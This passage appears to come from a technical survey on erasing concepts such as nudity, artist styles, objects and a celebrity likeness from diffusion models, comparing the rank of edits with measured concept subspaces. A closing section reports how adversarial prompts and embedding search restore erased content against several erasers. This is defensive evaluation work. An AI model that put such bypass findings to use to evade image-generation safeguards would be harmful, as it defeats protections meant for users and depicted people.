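The argument from rank to dimension needs test prompts that cover the concept, and which prompts those are depends on how thorough the removal has to be. Kim and Qi describe the goal of erasure in two ways. An edit should prevent the model from generating the target "across all inputs", but their formal definition asks for much less: a prompt that includes the target should not produce an image typical of it. At least three standards are possible:

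- Name removal: prompts containing the target's name no longer produce it.
- Paraphrase removal: synonyms and descriptions no longer produce it either.
- Complete removal: the model can't produce the content from any input.

In the idealised proof that a concept has at most $r$ dimensions, the columns of $C$ are all the embeddings that express the concept. For name removal, if the name is one token in one fixed prompt, $C$ has a single column, and a rank-one edit can map that column to zero whether the target is a teapot or violence in general. Each paraphrase adds a column, which can raise the rank of $WC$ but never lower it. Complete removal can't be defined by any list of text embeddings, because the U-Net can also continue a picture that already contains the object. A small edit can therefore remove the name without meeting either of the stricter standards.

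### Names and synonyms

Lu and colleagues tested both names and synonyms when they introduced MACE, the method that combines closed-form edits with rank-one adapters. They erased each of the ten object classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a separate edit. For each edit they generated 200 pictures from the object's name, 600 from three synonyms and 1,800 from the names of the other nine objects. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the object, averaged over the ten edits. ESD-x fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u fine-tunes everything else.

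| Method | Erased object, by name (%) | Erased object, by synonym (%) | Other objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 |
| ESD-x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 |
| ESD-u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 |

The unedited model scores lower on synonyms than on names, so the fair comparison is the proportional drop in recognition. The three methods that edit how the model processes text all reduced recognition more for names than for synonyms: UCE by 86% and 72%, ESD-x by 73% and 62%, and MACE by 91% and 87%. ESD-u reduced it by 81% for both, but did the most damage to other objects.

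The results behind these averages vary widely between objects. After UCE erased "cat", CLIP recognised a cat in 2.4% of pictures prompted with the name and 2.6% of those prompted with "feline", "kitty" and "housecat". After it erased "automobile", the figures were 4.7% for the name and 37.3% for "car", "vehicle" and "motorcar". For trucks, they were 20.6% for the name and 50.0% for synonyms.

The closed-form update may explain this. When UCE protects other concepts only with the general penalty, it shifts each synonym in proportion to the overlap between the synonym's embedding and the name's. The embedding of "kitty" may overlap more with that of "cat" than the embedding of "car" does with that of "automobile", which one could check directly. If so, the choice of target word also matters, and editing the more common word "car" might have covered the concept better at the same rank.

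After MACE erased "automobile", only 14.2% of the pictures generated from its synonyms were still recognisable, but this isn't clear evidence that removing synonyms takes a higher-rank edit. MACE's adapters have rank one, though its closed-form steps can add more rank. Lu and colleagues also set the weight that protects the rest of the model separately for each object, from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for airplanes, but ran the competing methods in their recommended configurations.

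It is also unclear where paraphrase ends and collateral damage begins. The synonyms for "frog" include "tadpole" and "amphibian". An edit scores better if it stops those words from producing frogs, but a user who wanted a picture of an amphibian might call that damage. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues raise the same problem for painters, asking whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch.

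All the synonyms in the MACE test are single words except "winged creature", so the results don't show what happens with descriptions such as "a metal tube with wings and jet engines".

### Narrow and broad targets

Removing the name may be nearly enough for a narrow target, because people have few ways to ask for it. Lyu and colleagues used a rank-one eraser on Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. When they compared pictures from the original and edited models, the copy-detection score was 0.04 for that print and 0.77 for his *Red Fuji*. The test prompts gave the prints' titles, as most people would when asking for either one.

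Nudity is different because prompts that don't mention it, such as a request for a Renaissance painting of Venus, can still produce it. Lyu and colleagues say this vagueness makes explicit content hard to erase, and that methods which depend on particular words fail on such prompts.

A broad target may also lack a single good direction to push in. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues this about methods that steer generation away from "unsafe" content without changing the weights. The unsafe signal mixes many things, so weak steering leaves the content in, while strong steering suppresses harmless features. A rank-one edit could face the same problem because it writes only one output direction in each matrix.

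Breadth alone doesn't determine how hard a target is to remove, though. In the MACE experiments, safe latent diffusion, which steers in this way, reduced nudity detections by 71%. But when it was used to erase CIFAR-10 objects, CLIP still recognised the target object in 84% of pictures.

### Nudity on the I2P benchmark

The usual test for nudity is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 risky prompts. Many of them never mention nudity, so I2P tests paraphrase removal more than name removal. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to redirect only the term "nudity" to the empty prompt, which reduced detections of nudity by 49%. An edit that also erased art styles and balanced gender across professions reduced them by 58%, and ESD-u reduced them by 64%. Lyu and colleagues report an 85.3% reduction with SPM, which also targeted only the term "nudity".

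The next table sets these figures beside those from the MACE paper, which are calculated from its counts.

| Model | Reduction in UCE paper (%) | In MACE paper (%) | In SPM paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 49 | 76 | – |
| UCE, combined with other goals | 58 | – | – |
| ESD-u | 64 | 83 | – |
| MACE | – | 85 | – |
| SPM | – | – | 85.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, retrained on filtered data | – | 21 (version 2.1) | under 30 (version 2.0) |

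Figures from different columns aren't comparable. UCE's result differs by 27 points between the first two papers, which is more than the gap between UCE and ESD-u in either. All three papers use the detector NudeNet, but Lyu and colleagues specify its third version, and Lu and colleagues specify a detection threshold of 0.6. The UCE paper reports the share of pictures that NudeNet classified as nude, whereas the MACE paper counts exposed body parts. The edits also differ. MACE's set-up uses four target phrases ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") and the anchor "a person wearing clothes".

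Measured reductions can differ widely even when the models compared are unedited. In the ESD experiments described earlier, Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 48% fewer images with exposed body parts than version 1.4. Lyu and colleagues compared the same versions on the same benchmark and found a reduction of less than 30%.

How completely an edit removes "nudity" also depends on which body parts the detector counts. In the MACE paper, 381 of the 743 detections for the unedited model are armpits, bellies and feet. These body parts make up two thirds of the detections that remained after UCE. Leaving them out raises UCE's reduction from 76% to 83% and MACE's from 85% to 90%. MACE's effect also varied by body part, with detections falling by 94% for female breasts but only 38% for feet.

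### Whether more terms mean better coverage

Editing more terms could help remove a broad concept, because each new embedding lets a closed-form edit act on another input direction. For example, adding "naked" might catch prompts whose embeddings overlap little with that of "nudity". But the published comparisons don't isolate the effect of adding terms.

The combined UCE edit raised the reduction from 49% to 58%, and its rank can be much higher than that of the edit to "nudity" alone. But the added terms were for art styles and professions, so better coverage of the ways to ask for nudity can't explain the improvement. The improvement may be a side effect of changing the matrices more.

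Gandikota and colleagues also edited 20 terms at once, including "theft", "hate", "nudity" and "sexual". They report that UCE then moderated content better than ESD-u, although ESD-u had been stronger on "nudity" alone. This is the most direct sign that editing more terms helps, but they show the results only in charts, and most of the 20 terms are unrelated to nudity.

The higher removal figures in the MACE paper don't show that using four phrases helped. UCE left 51% of detections in its own paper and 24% in MACE's, but the share that ESD-u left also fell by about half, from 36% to 17%. Extra rank can't explain ESD-u's improvement, because its rank was never limited.

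SPM's result suggests that the location and strength of an edit may matter more. Its rank-one adapters can respond to the picture as well as to words, and Lyu and colleagues trained the nudity eraser for longer and at a higher strength than their other erasers. They conclude that the single term "nudity" has a broad enough meaning in the model for erasure to work, but an eraser that responds to the picture could succeed even if the word covered the concept poorly.

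A fair test would add related terms one at a time to a single UCE edit, keeping the anchor, preserved concepts and detector fixed. A control would add the same number of unrelated terms. If only the related terms improved the result, the likely cause would be coverage rather than higher rank itself.

A drawback of the broader edit is that it also changes the pictures made from ordinary captions more. Those from ESD-u's nudity edit had an LPIPS distance of 0.23 from the original model's, compared with 0.12 for UCE.

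### Losing a concept and avoiding it

A model that can no longer draw churches and one that only steers away from them can produce similar pictures. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues point out that a diffusion model makes a coherent picture even from a string of random letters, so a coherent picture with no church in it shows only that the prompt didn't lead to a church.

To tell whether an edit had removed the model's ability to draw the target or only made the model avoid it, the researchers looked at what replaced the target as the edit became stronger. With gradient ascent, the pictures often settled on one nearby concept. The same happened with Task Vector, which fine-tunes the model towards the target and then moves the weights the opposite way. With both versions of ESD, the replacements were more varied and closer to what the model draws from an empty prompt. A model that still follows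 the prompt but can't draw the target should draw something close to it, so the consistent replacements suggest loss. They aren't proof, because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement, as UCE should whenever its anchor is a specific object.

Researchers have often recovered erased concepts from edited models. The rank of a successful edit may therefore reflect only how the test prompts lead the model to generate the concept, and it does not set an upper limit on the concept's dimension.

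The seven methods that Lu, Kriplani and colleagues compared did about equally well at name removal. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the target in less than 5% of pictures for every method. Gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO (an eraser designed to be robust) left the fewest traces on stricter tests. But the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52% to 60% of pictures for these three, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four. The tests did not cover abstract ideas such as violence, for which it is hard to say what a complete set of test prompts would contain.

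## Comparing edit rank with directly measured concept subspaces

Researchers can also estimate a concept's dimension without relying on whether an edit succeeds. They collect the model's vectors for many prompts about the concept and count the directions needed to represent them. Recent papers have used between one and twelve directions for a single concept, although rank-one edits can suppress concepts of the same kinds. These findings are compatible because an eraser can use what all versions of a concept share, while much of the count reflects how the versions differ. It is less certain that trained erasers work this way.

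### Counting directions

Suppose that $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are vectors from one place in the model, such as the text embeddings of "Van Gogh" in 500 different prompts, and that $\bar x$ is their mean. Principal component analysis computes the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^\top .$$

Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The measured dimension is the smallest $k$ for which

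$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j}\ge\tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses, such as 99%.

Some methods skip the subtraction of $\bar x$, which is known as centring, and apply singular value decomposition to the raw vectors. The average vector then counts as a direction too, and it is often the largest. For example, let every embedding of a concept consist of one fixed vector with a squared length of 90, plus variation along six other perpendicular directions with variances of 5, 2.5, 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The count depends heavily on centring and on the threshold:

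| Share required | Directions without centring | Directions with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4 |
| 95% | 2 | 5 |
| 99% | 5 | 6 |

Centring the vectors changes the count from the number of directions needed to reconstruct them to the number needed to tell one version of the concept from another. The average that centring subtracts needn't belong to the concept. If all the prompts begin with "a painting of", or if the encoder gives every text a common component, the average will contain that as well.

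The strongest claim that a concept has one direction comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*. They used ChatGPT to write varied prompts that shared only the concept, such as different objects painted in one artist's style. For Monet's style and for airplanes, the first component of the prompt embeddings carried far more variance than the second. But the algorithm they list doesn't subtract the mean, and any set of vectors with a large average would give a similar result. The finding shows that the embeddings have a lot in common, but it reveals little about how many ways they differ.

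Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They write each embedding as

$$e_i=\alpha_iv_c+o_i+\kappa_i ,$$

where $v_c$ is the concept's direction, $\alpha_i$ is its strength in prompt $i$, $o_i$ comes from the object in the prompt and $\kappa_i$ is everything else. They claim that the terms for objects and for everything else drop out of the covariance on average because they are independent, which would leave a matrix of rank one. Independence only removes the products of different terms, however. The objects still contribute their own variance, so the dominance of the first component is a measurement and doesn't follow from the model.

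### Prompts, layers and thresholds

*CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds a concept's subspace from a vocabulary of related words instead of one name. For sexual content, GPT-4 supplied words such as "unclothed" and "exposed" and put them into sentences. The researchers collected 4,769 embeddings from those words and from the markers that end each prompt, and kept the first five components. For each of 20 kinds of object, they collected about 1,500 embeddings and kept ten components.

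The higher count for objects is better explained by the prompts, since it would be surprising if an ordinary object had twice as many dimensions as sexual content. Tu and colleagues described each object in many artistic styles ("an image of {object} in {artistic style} style"), so some of the ten components probably describe styles. They also chose the number of components by how well erasure worked, not by the share of variance explained. Their decomposition doesn't subtract the mean, and some components may only separate ordinary words from end-of-prompt markers.

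The number of embeddings used to find the subspace affected ordinary images more than it affected erasure. With 50 embeddings for sexual content, a nudity detector found 93 exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts, compared with 87 with 4,000 embeddings. FID on ordinary captions, where lower is better, was 15.89 with 50 embeddings and 13.82 with 4,000. A small sample apparently gives directions that capture the target concept but also affect more unrelated content.

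The most detailed count of a concept's dimensions comes from image features. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 prompts about the singer Ariana Grande through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recorded the features at every image position in seven cross-attention layers. It gave more weight to prompts whose CLIP embeddings were closer to that of her name, subtracted the weighted mean, and kept the fewest directions that explained over 99% of the weighted variance.

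| Part of the U-Net | Channels | Directions kept in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1,280 | 8 |
| First group of later layers | 1,280 | 10, 7, 6 |
| Second group of later layers | 640 | 12, 10, 9 |

The mean is 8.86 directions. The count in one layer can be double that in another, even with the same singer, prompts and threshold, so a statement such as "this person has nine dimensions" is incomplete without the layer. The narrower layers need more directions, perhaps because they work at a higher resolution and their features vary more between small regions of the picture.

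The next table compares the three sets of counts.

| Source | Concept | Vectors | Mean subtracted | Directions | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | An artist's style or an object | Text embeddings | No | 1, plus any from further reference images | First component by design |
| Tu and colleagues | Sexual content | Text embeddings | No | 5 | Trade-off between erasure and image quality |
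| Tu and colleagues | Each of 20 objects | Text embeddings | No | 10 | Set for the method |
| Gong and colleagues | Ariana Grande | Image features | Yes | 6 to 12 per layer | Over 99% of weighted variance |

These differences don't tell us which concept is the most complex, because the measurements differ in so many other ways.

### A small subspace may not be specific to the concept

Gong and colleagues caution that their ranks show the sampled features are compact, but don't by themselves show that the directions are specific to the target. The features come from whole pictures, which contain clothes, hair, stages and backgrounds as well as a face. If 500 prompts about "a woman singing" gave nearly the same directions, the rank would describe pictures of singers in general.

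The opposite error is also possible. A face may fill only a small part of the picture, so the features that make it recognisable as Ariana Grande's could account for very little variance, and some might lie in the 1% that the threshold discards.

*GRACE* includes a formula that could test for specificity. If the columns of $V_m$ and $V_n$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspaces of two concepts, with $K_m$ and $K_n$ directions, their overlap is

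$$O_{mn}=\frac{\|V_m^\top V_n\|_F^2}{\min(K_m,K_n)} .$$

The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces in a layer with 1,280 channels would have an average overlap of about 0.006. Gong and colleagues use the formula to weaken erasers that would otherwise duplicate one another's effects. Applying it to the subspaces for Ariana Grande and an unnamed singer would show how much of Grande's subspace is specific to her.

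An ablation on nudity gives some evidence that measured directions help limit collateral damage. *GRACE* erases concepts with small nonlinear adapters, and training penalises any change they make outside the measured subspace. Removing this penalty raised the FID for preserved concepts from 19.27 to 28.30, and using ordinary PCA, without the weighting by prompt, raised it to 25.69. The detector found no nudity with or without the penalty, and the choice of subspace had no visible effect on erasure in this test. A control with a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the benefit comes from the measured directions, since frozen random directions gave most of the improvement in SuPLoRA's protection of broader categories.

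### A theoretical bound of 2,048 directions

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a low-dimensional signal in text-to-video models. They define a concept's direction as the difference between a layer's hidden state with the concept's prompt and with an empty prompt, for the same noisy video and step:

$$\Delta h=h(z_t,t,c^*)-h(z_t,t,\varnothing).$$

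This is a good starting point, because the subtraction removes much of what all prompts have in common. The bound on its rank comes from the structure of cross-attention. Attention runs in several parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. If a head has width $d_h$, its output is a matrix of attention weights times a value matrix with $d_h$ columns, so its rank is at most $d_h$. The difference between the outputs for two prompts has rank at most $2d_h$. Adding this up over $H$ heads and $L$ layers, and treating the rest of the network as linear, gives

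$$\operatorname{rank}\le 2\,H\,d_h\,L .$$

With one layer of 16 heads, each of width 64, the limit is 2,048. Liao and colleagues compare this with a hidden dimension of more than 10,000.

The bound is the same for any two prompts, whether nudity and an empty prompt or "teapot" and "kettle", so it can't show that one concept is simpler than another. It measures the capacity of the layers through which text reaches the video. It is also looser than necessary. The joined output of 16 heads of width 64 has only 1,024 columns, so the difference between two such outputs can't have a rank above 1,024. For a Stable Diffusion 1.5 layer with 1,280 channels and a combined head width of 1,280, the formula would give 2,560, twice the number of directions in the layer. *GRACE* needed between 6 and 10 directions in layers of that size.

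The rest of the theorem is that $k$ directions capture most of the signal if the remaining singular values are small. Liao and colleagues bound those values by assuming that the signal is already close to a rank-$k$ matrix. They acknowledge that how fast the values actually decay depends on the concept and the model, and has to be measured.

In practice, the intervention modules use far fewer directions than the bound allows, and the number depends on the model. Each module has 4 directions in CogVideoX-2B and 12 in the larger CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo, whether the target is nudity, a style or an object. One adapter on CogVideoX-2B erased five kinds of object together, reducing their average recognition from 81.5% to 4.0%. With the usual setting, each module had only four directions for the five kinds. This is possible partly because a gate controls each direction in response to the prompt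 and the picture, so the modules can use the same four directions differently for a church and a chainsaw.

### How one direction can cover many versions

Some algebra shows why a rank-one eraser can coexist with a larger measured dimension. Write each text embedding of a concept as $c_i=m+w_i$, where $m$ is the average and $w_i$ is what distinguishes version $i$. As in the earlier case of ten targets, a rank-one update $ba^\top$ can respond equally to every version, with $a\cdot c_i=1$ for all of them. For any two versions it follows that

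$$a\cdot(c_i-c_j)=0 .$$

The eraser's input direction is therefore perpendicular to every difference between versions. These differences span the subspace whose dimension PCA measures after centring. A suitable $a$ exists if $m$ lies outside that subspace.

The update adds the same vector $b$ to the key or value of every version, so the differences between them don't change. If $b=-Wm$, the rest of the network receives $Ww_i$, which is only what distinguishes that version from the others. The earlier two-embedding example left the same kind of residue. The proposed reconciliation, which the algebra can't confirm or rule out, is that the network usually can't draw the concept from this residue, or that a stronger $b$ steers the image away from the concept regardless.

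This argument fits text embeddings, and the large counts in *SliderSpace* and *ELROND*, better than it fits the counts from *GRACE*. The features in *GRACE* come from every position in the image, and a feature that marks the singer's face will be strong on the face and weak on the background. Because the feature varies within each picture, centring does not remove it. The direction an eraser needs could therefore be one of the 6 to 12.

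### Removing measured directions

Deleting a direction and looking at the resulting images tests whether the direction matters, which its share of variance can't show. Chen and colleagues took the components of prompts about Van Gogh's style and removed them one at a time, using the projection $I-u_ju_j^\top$. Removing the first component eliminated the style but kept the object in the picture, while removing the second did not eliminate the style. When they strengthened the first component in prompts that named no artist, the pictures gradually took on Van Gogh's style, which suggests that the component contains more than the average of all text embeddings. But these prompts asked for a sunflower and a village, both subjects Van Gogh painted, so other subjects would have made a better test.

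Removing a single direction was less successful at erasing an artist's style when the prompts didn't name the artist. In an ablation on Monet, Chen and colleagues first estimated the direction from prompts containing "Claude Monet". Removing it erased his style when the prompt named him, but not when the prompt was a phrase such as "in the style of water lily". They then used textual inversion to learn a new word from his painting *Water Lilies* and estimated the direction from prompts containing that word. Removing this second direction erased the style for the water-lily prompt but left traces of it for "in the style of impression sunrise".

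Their remedy was to add a direction for each further painting that an image-comparison network judged similar enough to the first. If the directions are $u_1,\dots,u_m$, the method multiplies the embeddings by

$$P=(I-u_1u_1^\top)\cdots(I-u_mu_m^\top),$$

which changes them by a matrix of rank at most $m$. The expanded version left no visible trace of Monet in the examples. The paper gives neither the value of $m$ nor a score with and without expansion, so the size of the gain is unknown. The number of directions also depends on the similarity threshold and on how many paintings the researchers supply.

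Scores for the complete method suggest that wider coverage may also impair other concepts. When Chen and colleagues erased each CIFAR-10 object in turn, CLIP recognised the target in 8.0% of images generated from synonyms, compared with 10.5% for MACE. It recognised the other objects 91.1% of the time, compared with 97.4% for MACE. Either expansion or textual inversion might explain both differences.

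Tu and colleagues come closest to testing the reconciliation numerically. They removed increasing numbers of components from the embeddings of the I2P prompts and counted the exposed body parts in the resulting images. They measured FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions.

| Components removed | Detections | Reduction (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 743 | – | 14.04 | 31.34 |
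| 1 | 314 | 58 | 13.52 | 30.88 |
| 3 | 243 | 67 | 13.56 | 30.87 |
| 5 | 84 | 89 | 13.66 | 30.80 |
| 7 | 78 | 90 | 13.78 | 30.51 |
| 9 | 62 | 92 | 14.21 | 30.43 |

The first component alone achieved about two thirds of the reduction that five achieved together, which supports the idea of a strong shared direction, but it still left 314 detections, far from complete removal. Adding the second and third components prevented 71 more detections, and adding the fourth and fifth prevented another 159, even though the fourth and fifth carry less variance. Variance is therefore a poor guide to which directions matter for the image.

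Another part of the method probably makes the first component look weaker than it is. After removing the components, CE-SDWV adjusts the embeddings to bring the noise prediction back towards the original, and it blocks these adjustments only along the removed directions. When it removes only one component, the adjustments can restore sexual content along all the others. With five components removed, there were 84 detections with the adjustments, 78 without them and 134 when they were allowed in any direction. Repeating the sweep without adjustments would be a better test of the first component.

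Removing a component is also milder than pushing the picture away from the target, as SPM does. At rank one, SPM reduced nudity detections by 85.3%, which is close to the result for five components here. However, when Chen and colleagues tested SPM on the more explicit I2P prompts, detections fell by only 41%, from 376 to 221. These two SPM results differ too much for us to say how many measured components one trained direction can replace.

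### Attacks on erasers of different rank

If one shared direction suppresses a concept while the others remain, a rank-one eraser should work on ordinary prompts but fail against attacks that use the remaining directions. Gong and colleagues tested SPM, a rank-one eraser, and their own method, GRACE, on both. On ordinary prompts for Snoopy, SPM reduced the CLIP score from 28.32 to 19.38 and GRACE reduced it to 20.07, so SPM was at least as strong.

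They then used Ring-A-Bell, which generates adversarial prompts, and Adversarial Search, which looks for text embeddings that bring the concept back. The table shows how often detectors found nudity or recognised Ariana Grande, and includes ESD for comparison.

| Model | Nudity, adversarial prompts (%) | Ariana Grande, adversarial prompts (%) | Nudity, embedding search (%) | Ariana Grande, embedding search (%) |
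|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.5 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 89.5 |
| SPM | 14.5 | 15.0 | 47.0 | 68.0 |
| ESD | 12.0 | 12.5 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| GRACE | 0.0 | 2.0 | 41.5 | 36.0 |

SPM did fail more often under attack than GRACE, as the reconciliation predicts. But ESD was no more robust than SPM overall, even though nothing limited its rank. Extra directions are therefore not enough to make an eraser robust. GRACE's advantage may come from its nonlinear adapters, its gates or its training loss.

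Evidence suggests that the text embeddings of some concepts share a strong component, and removing it can suppress much of the content. It is still a conjecture that trained rank-one erasers succeed by using this component. To test it, one could take a finished eraser for Van Gogh and compute $a\cdot c$ for his name, for descriptions of his style and for other painters. If the conjecture is right, $a\cdot c$ should be nearly the same for his name and for descriptions of his style, and $a$ should have little overlap with the directions along which those embeddings differ. Removing only those directions should then leave the pictures less varied but still recognisably in his style.
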